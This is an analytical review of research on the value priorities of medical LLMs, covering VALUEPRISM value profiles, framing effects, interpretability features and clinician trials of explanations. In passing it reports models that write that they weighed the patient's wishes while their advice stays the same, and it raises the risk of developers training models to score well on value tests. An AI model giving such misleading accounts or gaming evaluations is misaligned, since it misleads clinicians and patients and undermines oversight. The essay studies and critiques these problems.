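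Feature labels can also be misleading. Ahsan and Wallace found that a feature with the published label "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" was active on heart valve replacements in discharge notes. Another, labelled as being about highway development, responded to terms such as "bypass" and concerned blood flow. They wrote new labels based on clinical text, which helps, but a label can fit the examples and still be wrong. Ma and Liang (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined features that seemed to represent reasoning. Depending on the model and data, between 45 and 90 per cent of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning.

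A feature labelled "respects the patient's wishes" could fail in the same way. An auditor could test for this by putting the phrase "the patient's wishes" into a paragraph about hospital parking. If the feature activated, it would be detecting the phrase, and its activity on Leon's record would show only that his doctor had mentioned what he wanted.

The hardest problem is that nobody knows in advance the rate at which an existing LLM trades survival against time at home, so there is nothing to compare a probe's reading with. By contrast, Basu and colleagues could check a hazard probe against doctors' earlier judgments of which cases were hazardous, and Ahsan and Wallace chose tasks in which race should make no difference. Researchers could train a small model to use a known rate, such as counting a day in a facility as 0.16 of a day at home, and see whether the tools recovered it. If the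 tools failed, that would be a good reason not to rely on them, though success would not prove that they work on a hospital's LLM. For an existing model, the closest thing to an independent check is the pattern of its choices, which Chandak and colleagues measured.

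## Can a model's value priorities be measured from its choices?

Health researchers often infer a patient's priorities from her choices. In a discrete choice experiment, they repeatedly ask someone to choose between two options, such as treatments that differ in survival, side effects and time in hospital. Someone who keeps accepting bad side effects for a small gain in survival evidently gives survival a high weight. With enough choices, researchers can estimate a weight for every attribute. The method should also work on an AI system, because it needs only the options and the answers.

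In principle, it could even find the rate that matters to Leon. Suppose his hospital ran many copies of his record through its LLM. Each copy would say that dialysis would give him 15 fewer days at home, but the number of extra days in a facility would vary. If the LLM switched to recommending dialysis once the gain reached 30 days, it would be treating a day in a facility as worth half a day at home (15 / 30 = 0.5), as Frank does. If it switched only at 150 days, its rate would be 0.1, the same as Leon's.

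Chandak and colleagues cite discrete choice experiments as a precedent, but their instrument, VALUEPRISM, estimates more broadly how a decision-maker ranks the four principles of medical ethics. The weight on autonomy is the most relevant to Leon. Every case states what the patient or family wants, and an option that overrides the patient's wish counts as violating autonomy.

### Fifty dilemmas

VALUEPRISM has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable options. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are disproportionate. The options are to insert a new line and continue ventilation, or to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

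GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, drafted the cases from examples in the medical literature. Doctors reviewed 110 of the 287 drafts that completed the automated checks. They rejected 60, often because the answer depended on medical evidence rather than values or because the dilemma seemed contrived, and edited 24 of the remaining 50.

Each option has a tag for each principle, which is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. At least two principles must be at stake in every case, and neither option can be better all round. The people and models making the decisions never saw the tags.

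### From choices to a value profile

For each case, the researchers subtract the second option's tags from the first's, which gives a difference *d* for each principle. They then assume that the probability *p* of choosing the first option depends on those differences and on four weights:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*(A) × *d*(A) + *w*(B) × *d*(B) + *w*(N) × *d*(N) + *w*(J) × *d*(J)

The letters stand for autonomy, beneficence, nonmaleficence and justice. In an invented case, Leon has a serious infection and refuses to go into hospital, and his doctors disagree about whether he is well enough to decide. The first option is to admit him anyway, which would take the last free bed. The second is to treat him at home, where he would be in more danger. The weights below are also invented.

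| Principle | Admit Leon | Treat him at home | Difference | Weight | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0.8 | −1.6 |
| Beneficence | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Nonmaleficence | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| Justice | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The total is −0.9, so the chance of admitting Leon is 1 / (1 + exp(0.9)), or about 29 per cent. If the weight on autonomy falls from 0.8 to 0.1, the total becomes +0.5 and the chance rises to 62 per cent. In the real study, the choices and tags are known, and software works backwards to find the weights that best reproduce the choices.

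To make decision-makers comparable, Chandak and colleagues convert the four weights into a value profile, a set of shares that add up to 100 per cent:

share of a principle = exp(*w* / 0.262) / the sum of exp(*w* / 0.262) over all four

The first set of weights gives autonomy a share of 61 per cent, beneficence 19, nonmaleficence 13 and justice 6. With the lower weight for autonomy, its share is about 10 per cent. Converting weights to shares exaggerates the differences between values. In the first set, autonomy has 1.6 times the weight of beneficence but more than three times the share, so the shares don't measure how much of one value the model trades for another.

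The figure of 0.262 comes from a simulation in which 500 artificial decision-makers with known priorities answered the 50 cases. It was the value that recovered those priorities most accurately. Studies of values in a model's activations have lacked this kind of check against known answers. The test was easy, though, because the artificial decision-makers followed the same equation that the method assumes.

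### Consistent models and divided doctors

In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues presented each case ten times to each of 12 LLMs. They prompted the models to act as an experienced physician and choose one of the two options. Twenty-five US doctors answered the same cases once each in an unpaid online survey that took about an hour.

The doctors often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. The models almost always gave the same answer when a case was repeated, and 11 of the 12 did so all ten times in at least half of the cases. They were no less consistent on the cases that divided the doctors. Without an instruction to choose, the models still recommended one option in about 99 per cent of their replies.

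This doesn't show that a model is more consistent than a doctor, since no doctor answered a case twice. But one model can advise more patients than one doctor can. Patients who see different doctors get different judgements, and Leon could ask for a second opinion. If every clinic in his region used the same LLM, he might get the same judgement at all of them.

The table shows the pooled profile of the doctors and the profiles of six models.

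| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 doctors, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 12.8% | 16.1% | 32.0% | 39.1% |
| Grok 4 | 8.1% | 43.1% | 8.5% | 40.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 6.9% | 58.5% | 16.9% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

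To judge whether a model was unusual, the researchers measured how far each doctor's profile was from the pooled profile of the others. Eight of the 12 models were within the range that covers 95 per cent of those distances. The other four, listed last in the table, were outside it and gave autonomy far less weight than the doctors did.

The finding that most models fall within the doctors' range offers limited reassurance, because the test combines all four principles and a model can pass it with a very low weight on autonomy. The lowest share that any single doctor gave autonomy was 16.7 per cent, and six of the 12 models were below that, including two that passed. The individual doctors' profiles are rough, however, since each rests on only 50 answers. The result also depends on the statistical method. A second analysis in the same study gave eight models at least an 88 per cent probability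 of being outside the doctors' range, although the researchers think its method probably made that range too narrow.

### Explanations that mention both sides

The models' written answers would not have revealed these differences. Chandak and colleagues used another LLM to label each sentence of the answers with the principles it discussed. On average, with each side of the dilemma counted equally, the answers mentioned 86 per cent of the relevant principles. Some principles got less space than others, and the researchers suggest that models may write more about those that favour their choice. Two reviewers each rejected the labels on about 14 per cent of the sentences they checked, and unsupported labels could inflate the 86 per cent figure.

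An LLM that gives little weight to autonomy may still write a respectful sentence about Leon's wish before recommending that he go into hospital. In Basu's experiment with patient preferences, models similarly wrote that they had taken the patient's values into account, whether or not their advice changed.

In a further test, closer to Leon's question, the researchers reworded the phrases that carried the values in each case, such as a statement of what the patient wanted. The three models in this test departed from their usual choices less than 9 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the original text was run again. When the researchers reversed the meaning of the phrases, for example by saying that the patient preferred the other treatment, the figure rose to 23 per cent. The models were therefore responding to content as well as wording, but they still kept to their usual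 choices in about three-quarters of runs after the reversal. Some of the reversed phrases concerned other principles, so this average does not measure how often a model would ignore a patient's wish.

### Tags, panel and funding

The profiles depend heavily on the tags. Eight doctors tagged the cases again without seeing the original tags, and any two agreed on only 59 per cent of tags. They usually disagreed about whether a principle was at stake, and much less often about whether an option promoted or violated it. When the researchers recalculated the profiles with the new tags, the top-ranked principle stayed the same for 6 of the 12 models, and the full ranking of the four principles stayed the same for only 2.

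The comparison with the doctors was more robust. With the new tags, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large were still closest to the panel, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro were still furthest from it. A hospital could reasonably conclude from this study that GPT-5.2's choices were unlike the panel's, but it should be much more cautious about the claim that Claude Opus 4.5 puts nonmaleficence first.

The tags also don't record magnitude. An option that violates nonmaleficence scores −1 whether the foreseeable harm is a sore arm or a death. Leon and Frank differ only in how much each thing matters to them, which a tag cannot represent.

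The researchers recruited the doctors mainly through academic medical centres and describe the panel as a convenience sample. Its 43.7 per cent for autonomy is not a standard that all doctors meet or that patients have endorsed. The forced choice between two options is also artificial. In practice, Leon's doctor could propose a month's trial of dialysis, ask his family to join the conversation, or wait.

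OpenAI part-funded the study, and its models drafted the cases and extracted the choices from the answers. The results don't favor the company, because GPT-5.2 differed from the doctors more than any other model did. The cases, answers and code are public, so other researchers can check them.

### How the question changes the priorities

A model's value profile would be most useful if it stayed the same however someone asked, but research on organ allocation suggests it may not. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 289 people who chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each of the eight imaginary patients was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Every participant judged all 28 possible pairs.

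People generally gave age priority over drinking and favoured the younger patient, but they made exceptions. Many of the models put drinking first. Some never made exceptions, including the two DeepSeek models, which chose the younger patient whatever the other facts were. For models like these, there is no rate of exchange between youth and other factors to measure, because nothing in the test outweighed youth.

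In the main experiment, the researchers kept the earlier questions and answers in the chat, as a person would remember them. When they asked each question in a fresh chat instead, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from prioritizing drinking habits to prioritizing age. In the fresh chats, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no clear priority between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, and picked whichever patient was labelled "Patient A".

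These are older models, and newer ones may have less of this problem. In a related set of 14 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all its preferences when the researchers removed the memory, shuffled the questions or swapped the patients' positions. But a hospital would still want to know whether the advice for Leon could depend on which patients his doctor had asked about earlier that morning.

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models answer by flipping a coin. People chose this option quite often, but the models rarely did. Further training on 3,960 human decisions improved one small model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58 to 77 per cent accuracy at predicting people's choices. The training also taught models to flip coins, but mostly when the person had made a definite choice.

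The second study of framing, *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026), gave 11 models 208 rare-disease cases that each set two values against each other, and asked for a one-letter answer. It calculated how often each model chose a value when that value was one of the two options. Justice had the highest rate in every model, at 57 to 70 per cent. The models most often favoured justice in the sense of sharing resources equally, and less often in the sense of giving priority to the sickest patients.

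The researchers report that the models' priorities depended strongly on who was making the decision, which they call an authority bias. In three GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when the decision-maker in the case was an individual as when it was a committee.

The evidence for that bias is weaker than it appears from the number, because the researchers compared different cases instead of changing only the decision-maker in the same case. Of the 357 responses to cases involving justice, 324 came from cases with a committee. The alternative to autonomy was therefore often justice in committee cases, and more often beneficence in individuals' cases. Justice was usually chosen over autonomy, but autonomy was usually chosen over beneficence, so a model unaffected by the decision-maker would still have chosen autonomy less often in the committee cases.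 A better test would change "the ethics committee" to "the patient" and leave the rest of the case unchanged.

The rare-disease results also contrast with those from VALUEPRISM, although Chandak and Isaac Kohane worked on both. Claude 4 Sonnet chose justice in nearly 69 per cent of the rare-disease cases where it was an option, while a later Claude model, Opus 4.5, gave justice a share of 5.1 per cent in VALUEPRISM. Zhao and colleagues found that the values chosen barely depended on the model, but the VALUEPRISM profiles varied about as much between models as between doctors. A value profile depends partly on the test used to produce it, and these studies used different models, cases, answer formats and measures, any of which could explain the contrast.

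Instructions can also change how much weight a model gives to each value. Outside medicine, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, asked models how a speaker would describe, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. From the multiple-choice answers, they estimated how much weight each model gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. Telling a model to prioritise one of these goals shifted its weights in the expected direction, and by more than the same instruction shifts people's. If medical LLMs respond in the same way, a hospital's standing instructions could give its system different priorities from those researchers measured.

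### The process behind a choice

Different processes can produce the same choices. Suppose a model always recommends the more intensive treatment, regardless of the patient's interests. If doctors usually tag that treatment as promoting beneficence, the model will get a high weight on beneficence. GPT-5.2's 67.6 per cent could partly reflect such a habit, and we can't rule that out from its choices alone. Activation methods might eventually distinguish a habit from a priority. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether models represent the four principles internally in a way that affects their decisions.

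A profile is also an average over the cases in the test. If a model defers to patients under 60 and overrides those over 75, its weight on autonomy might look moderate, which would badly mislead Leon, who is 78. VALUEPRISM does not measure how the weights vary with a patient's circumstances and lists this as future work. A partial check would be to fit the weights to 40 of the cases and see how well they predict the model's choices in the other ten. Good predictions would make it more reasonable to apply the profile to similar dilemmas, though dialysis in old age might still be too different from the test cases.

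### Labels for a model's values

In 2026, *NEJM AI* published a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, which would disclose a medical AI's priorities to its users. The idea is attractive because a hospital choosing between two equally accurate systems currently has little way of knowing whether one tends to override patients, and even a rough label could prompt the hospital to ask about this.

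Someone would have to update the labels as models change. When Chandak and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, autonomy's share was 12.0 per cent, about twice its share for GPT-5.2, and justice's share had fallen from 14.2 to 5.9 per cent. The two models' usual recommendations differed in 6 of the 50 cases. The newer model was just inside the doctors' range, so a label made in January that placed the model outside it would have been wrong by the summer.

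Developers know when they have changed a model, but they benefit from a flattering label. Hospitals know what standing instructions they have added, but few are likely to have the staff to repeat the tests after every update. An independent body would be more credible than either, as long as it could test the system as the hospital had set it up.

Developers might also train their models to do well on the test, a risk Chandak's team acknowledges. Keeping the cases secret would make that harder, but it would also stop outsiders from checking the tags, which are the weakest part of the method.

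Doctors and patients could also easily misread the numbers, for example by taking "Autonomy: 10 per cent" to mean that the system follows the wishes of one patient in ten. In the invented case of Leon's infection, the decision-maker with that profile would still have a 38 per cent chance of treating him at home, as he wants. A better label might report how often the system's advice changes when the patient's stated wish changes but the medical facts don't. That figure would be easier to understand and would not depend on anyone's tags.

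## Do explanations help clinicians notice when a model is wrong?

Hospitals usually treat an AI system's output as advice and leave the final decision to a doctor. Even a seriously flawed explanation might be worth having if it helped the doctor reject bad advice. Suppose a system says that Leon has pneumonia and shows his doctor a heat map of his X-ray. The map should make her more likely to accept the diagnosis when it is right and less likely when it is wrong.

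The main danger is automation bias. Hatherley and colleagues cite a source that defines it as using a machine's output in place of a careful search for information. Doctors can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it came from a machine.

### Average accuracy and trust

A rise in automation bias can go unnoticed in a trial that reports only average accuracy. Suppose a doctor makes a yes-or-no diagnosis for each of 100 patients, with advice from a model. A merely persuasive explanation makes her agree with the model more often, whether or not the model is right.

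| | Agrees when the model is right | Agrees when the model is wrong | Correct diagnoses if the model is right about 90 patients | Correct diagnoses if the model is right about 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 50% | 77 | 65 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 80% | 83 | 55 |

With the better model, the explanation raises the clinician's score from 77 to 83, even though she catches only two of the model's ten errors instead of five. Researchers who tested the explanation only with this model would report a benefit. If the hospital used the same explanation with the worse model, her score would fall from 65 without the explanation to 55 with it.

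Reported trust is an even weaker measure. In the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four of seven imaging studies linked explanations to greater trust, but greater trust is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted the model less than it deserved. Hatherley and colleagues mention an experiment in which explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice can create.

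Doctors' opinions of advice can also differ from how they use it. University of Toronto's *Making AI more 'explainable' in health-care settings may lead to more mistakes* describes research by Marzyeh Ghassemi in which experts rated advice as less reliable when they thought it came from an AI, but were still as likely as novices to base their decisions on it.

### Heat maps for biased models

In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether clinicians can spot a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each clinician assessed nine cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, using the patient's symptoms, laboratory results and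 chest X-ray.

According to The Hospitalist, clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, which gave a baseline accuracy of 73 per cent. They saw the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some of the predictions came from a model trained to be reasonably accurate. Others came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy in each condition:

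| | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased predictions made clinicians about 11 points less accurate than they had been without AI. The heat maps recovered about a fifth of that loss, but Healthcare Dive reports that the recovery was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, so the additional errors were mainly diagnoses of conditions that patients did not have.

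Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. The maps seem to have been roughly faithful, since they highlighted bones when a model was relying on age. But even with a faithful explanation, a clinician may not realise that a pneumonia model shouldn't rely on collarbones, or may realise it and still not discount the prediction.

The trial was a web survey, its participants were younger than average for the profession, and their answers did not affect real patients. They also saw only six predictions, which gave them little chance to learn that a model was unreliable. A doctor who used the same system every day might get better at noticing its errors, or might stop looking at the maps.

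An inherently interpretable model would not necessarily make errors easier to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an experiment Ghassemi cites, people were less likely to catch a model's obvious errors when they could see its formula than when the model was a black box.

### Trials in which the advice was always right

Several encouraging results come from trials that could not have detected automation bias. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays each, with a correct suggested diagnosis. For half of each physician's cases, the X-ray could also have arrows pointing to the area behind the diagnosis. The arrows improved accuracy by 5.7 per cent among physicians in internal and emergency medicine. Radiologists improved by 3.4 per cent,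 which could be due to chance.

Every suggested diagnosis was correct, and the researchers counted physicians as accurate when they agreed with it. A physician who accepted all the advice without looking at the X-rays would therefore have scored 100 per cent. A radiologist had drawn the arrows, so they were better than many post-hoc explanations. Gaube and colleagues wanted to test an ideal case, and they warn that physicians in their previous study often failed to reject wrong advice.

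*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) has the same limitation and acknowledges that it cannot address automation bias. Many other studies do not test explanations on clinicians. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (2026) reviewed 20 studies and found that 15 did not mention explanations. None of the 20 checked whether clinicians understood an explanation or whether it affected their decisions.

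### Skin lesions and brain scans

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested a more informative kind of explanation. The system looked for features that dermatologists recognise, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. It then listed the features and outlined them on the image. Because the diagnosis depends on the listed features, the list should reflect how the system reached it more faithfully than an ordinary heat map would.

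The study had three phases and 116 clinicians. Their average accuracy was 66.2 per cent without help, 72.3 per cent with the system's diagnosis and 73.2 per cent when they also saw the explanation. The last increase was not statistically significant. But the explanation raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12 per cent and their trust in the system by 18 per cent.

Clinicians' agreement with the system's wrong diagnoses rose from 63 to 67.9 per cent. The rise could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, but there is no sign that the explanation helped clinicians catch errors. They also went through the phases in the same order and saw the same images again, so familiarity may explain some of their extra confidence.

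A later study with 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), had a better result. Accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7 per cent with the explanation, a significant increase. But only 34 dermatologists improved, while 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

Explanations added less in a trial with brain scans. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone and 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction. Adding a SmoothGrad saliency map brought this to 88.5 per cent, not a significant improvement. The trial was one of only eight studies in the review, or 15.7 per cent, rated at low risk of bias.

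### When a heat map helps

The best evidence that explanations can help doctors reject wrong advice comes from a study of lung lesion detection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Julian Senoner and colleagues (2024) asked radiologists to look for lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw only the model's output had a balanced accuracy of 79.1 per cent, while those who also saw heat maps reached 83.8 per cent. Hatherley and colleagues report that experts with explanations were more likely to follow the model when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

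Both groups detected 90.4 per cent of diseased cases. Balanced accuracy is the average of that rate and the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, so the heat maps would have raised the second share from about 68 to 77 per cent, reducing false alarms. In Jabbour's trial, false alarms were the main problem, and heat maps barely helped.

The difference may lie in what each map let a clinician check. A lung lesion is in one place, so a radiologist can check the highlighted spot for one. The maps for Jabbour's biased models highlighted bones, and the clinicians, who were not imaging specialists, had to work out what that meant for a diagnosis of pneumonia. The two trials also used different models and tasks, so this is only a likely explanation.

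In a small study of cancer staging, *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), radiologists said that one type of explanation let them verify individual lesions and so find local errors. It did not help them evaluate the logic of the overall classification. They trusted another type most because it resembled clinical reasoning, but it took more effort to use.

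Doctors may not know which explanations affect them. Health Imaging's *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?* describes a trial with 220 physicians, including 132 radiologists. The AI's explanations were either local, pointing to an area of the X-ray, or global, using similar images from earlier examinations. Each physician read eight X-rays with a simulated assistant, according to Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Care to Explain?* that the type of explanation changed both diagnostic performance and trust, even when physicians were unaware of the effect. A hospital that asked its doctors which format helped them most could easily choose the wrong one.

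### Reasons written by an LLM

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of written explanations with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from CT or MRI images and a short description. One group had no help. The other three received advice from GPT-4, now an old model, each in a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

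The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. They were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis, although the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. The next table shows how often GPT-4 was right and how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis. The ranges reflect separate results for correct and incorrect explanations.

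| Format | GPT-4 was right | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw the LLM's reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw no reasoning. They did better than that group, apparently because they accepted more of the right answers. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct an LLM's errors, but this is true only in comparison with the list, which made radiologists follow wrong diagnoses at least twice as often.

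The reasoning group also received more correct diagnoses. GPT-4 solved 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. That one extra case could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points, if no radiologist would have solved it after seeing a wrong diagnosis. The reasoning group still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. In a stricter comparison, limited to cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, reasoning had no significant effect. The researchers note that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference.

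The quality of the reasoning seemed to matter little. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, radiologists accepted it 91 per cent of the time with correct reasoning and 94 per cent with incorrect reasoning. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the image and ignored the text, but if they had been using the reasoning to check the answer, they would probably have accepted it less often when the reasoning was incorrect. Radiologists in all three groups found GPT-4's help about equally useful, so their ratings did not show that the list was misleading them.

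This trial provides fairly good support for showing doctors an LLM's reasoning instead of a list of possibilities, but little evidence that doctors who read the reasoning will catch more errors than doctors who see only the answer.

### SHAP scores

Recent evidence on SHAP is harder to interpret because researchers often introduce the scores and the model at the same time. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians each assessed ten real patients with lung cancer. They predicted whether treatment would control the disease, first without help and then with a model's prediction and its SHAP scores. Accuracy rose from 57 to 65 per cent and sensitivity from 72 to 87 per cent, while specificity fell slightly.

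The physicians might have improved just as much with the prediction alone. A third phase, with the prediction but no scores, would have helped to separate the effect of the scores from that of the prediction. The physicians' sensitivity also rose while their specificity fell, which would happen if the tool simply made them say "yes" more often.

Researchers can also isolate the effect of an explanation by falsifying it. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes a test in which researchers created false explanations of recommended insulin doses by shuffling the features and their contributions, then showed them to physicians without saying that anything was wrong. The test covered only ten cases, but a larger version could show whether physicians read these explanations closely enough for a false one to matter.

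### Deciding before seeing the advice

Some researchers try to reduce automation bias by changing when doctors see the system's advice. Hatherley and colleagues recommend "cognitive forcing", in which the software makes a doctor wait thirty seconds or record her own judgement before it shows a recommendation and an explanation. She then has her own opinion to compare with the system's.

Forming a hypothesis before seeing the AI's advice may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had little effect afterwards. A doctor who has already made up her mind may be harder to mislead but also harder to correct. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are.

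### Advice that conflicts with what the patient wants

None of these trials measured whether clinicians noticed a mismatch between a recommendation and the patient's values. Most of them concerned diagnosis, where the correct answer does not depend on the patient's values and a later scan or a panel of experts can usually confirm it.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) came closer to a decision like Leon's because it involved treatment. Physicians in a simulated intensive-care unit assessed six mannequin patients with sepsis and prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure. Some of the AI's recommendations were safe and others unsafe. Other doctors who tried out the scenarios agreed with 93 per cent of the safety ratings. Doctors could not rate advice to start dialysis in the same way, because it may be right for Frank and wrong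 for Leon.

A mismatch with the patient's values might be easier to notice than a wrong diagnosis. A doctor who knows what Leon wants doesn't need a heat map or SHAP score to see that dialysis conflicts with it. But she may not have asked him, or she may assume the system has already taken his wish into account. Even an explanation as uninformative as the LLMs' acknowledgements in Basu's experiment could encourage that assumption.

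Researchers could test this by giving doctors Leon's record, including his wish to be at home, and a recommendation. Half the doctors would get a recommendation that suits Leon, and half would get one that suits Frank. Within each half, some would see no explanation and others would see a sentence claiming that the system had weighed the patient's wish. Researchers would then count how many doctors changed the recommendation or said they would discuss it with Leon. If the sentence led fewer doctors to do either when the recommendation suited Frank, the explanation would have made them worse at protecting Leon's interests.

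## Is an approximate explanation enough to justify a decision to a patient?

A doctor who follows a system's advice may have to defend it to the patient. Suppose the hospital's software recommends conservative management for Leon, and a post-hoc tool attributes this mostly to his age and heart disease. The tool only approximates the software, so those may not be the factors that produced the recommendation. Philosophers, lawyers and doctors disagree about whether Leon's doctor can use such an explanation to justify the decision to him, and some think Leon needs a different kind of information.

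### False understanding

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) points out that explanation tools usually fit a second, simpler model to the black box's outputs, as LIME does. The advice still comes from the black box, so the reasons in the explanation may have played no part in producing it. A doctor who reads them gets what the paper calls "ersatz understanding", a false impression that she knows how the system works.

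Babic and colleagues add that changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a very different explanation, and even experts may be unable to say why. Readers also tend to fit explanations into stories they already believe. Medicine has a long history of treatments that seemed to make sense but didn't work, so the researchers would rather regulators ask for clinical trials than explanations, at least for higher-risk devices. They compare medical AI to a prescription drug. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug, but they reasonably trust it because a regulator has approved it and other experts keep examining it.

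Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) similarly argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to work for decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations. They don't reject explanations for every purpose. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argued in a talk that explanations should help people audit systems for flaws and biases.

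The comparison with drugs works well for diagnosis. If a network has reliably detected fluid on the lungs in several hospitals, Leon's doctor can use it without knowing how it does so. The comparison works less well for a treatment recommendation. A trial can show that a drug prevents strokes, but not that Leon should put up with the clinic visits. Similarly, a trial of the dialysis software would have to count some outcome as success. If it counted survival, software that recommended dialysis to everyone might do well, and Leon could still object that it ignored his values. *To explain or not to explain?* points out that clinicians may not agree on a correct answer in some cases, and treats this as an argument against explanations, but it is at least as much of a problem for validation.

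Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing, such as when a hospital uses predictions of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They would want an inherently interpretable model here, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because patients should know in advance how the hospital will decide. I think the exception should also cover software that ranks treatments for Leon, because it too applies a rule about which outcomes count, and he has an interest in knowing that rule even when he isn't competing with anyone for a machine.

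### A decision that fits the patient's values

In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Anantharaman Muralidharan, Julian Savulescu and Owen Schaefer argue that a treatment decision is justifiable to a patient only if it fits her values and she can see why it does. If no available option fits her values well, the one that fits best meets the first condition.

To defend the second condition, they imagine a doctor who chooses a treatment without discussing it and tells the patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years. He is right about what suits her, and she has good reason to believe him. They still consider him authoritarian, because he made her decision for her and gave her no way to reason about it. Software with an excellent record of matching patients' wishes would put Leon in the same position, so validation alone would not satisfy them.

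They also think that revealing the model's reasoning would be the wrong remedy. That reasoning shows how the output depended on the inputs, but the patient needs to know whether the decision is right for her. Bad reasoning can lead to a good decision. In their example, Hal has terminal cancer, and chemotherapy would give him six more months with a great deal of suffering. He has settled his affairs and has no family event to wait for. A model recommends palliative care, and LIME shows that it relied heavily on his playing badminton, which happened to correlate with that recommendation in the training data. The explanation is faithful, but it might lead Hal to reject the advice and choose chemotherapy, which would make him worse off.

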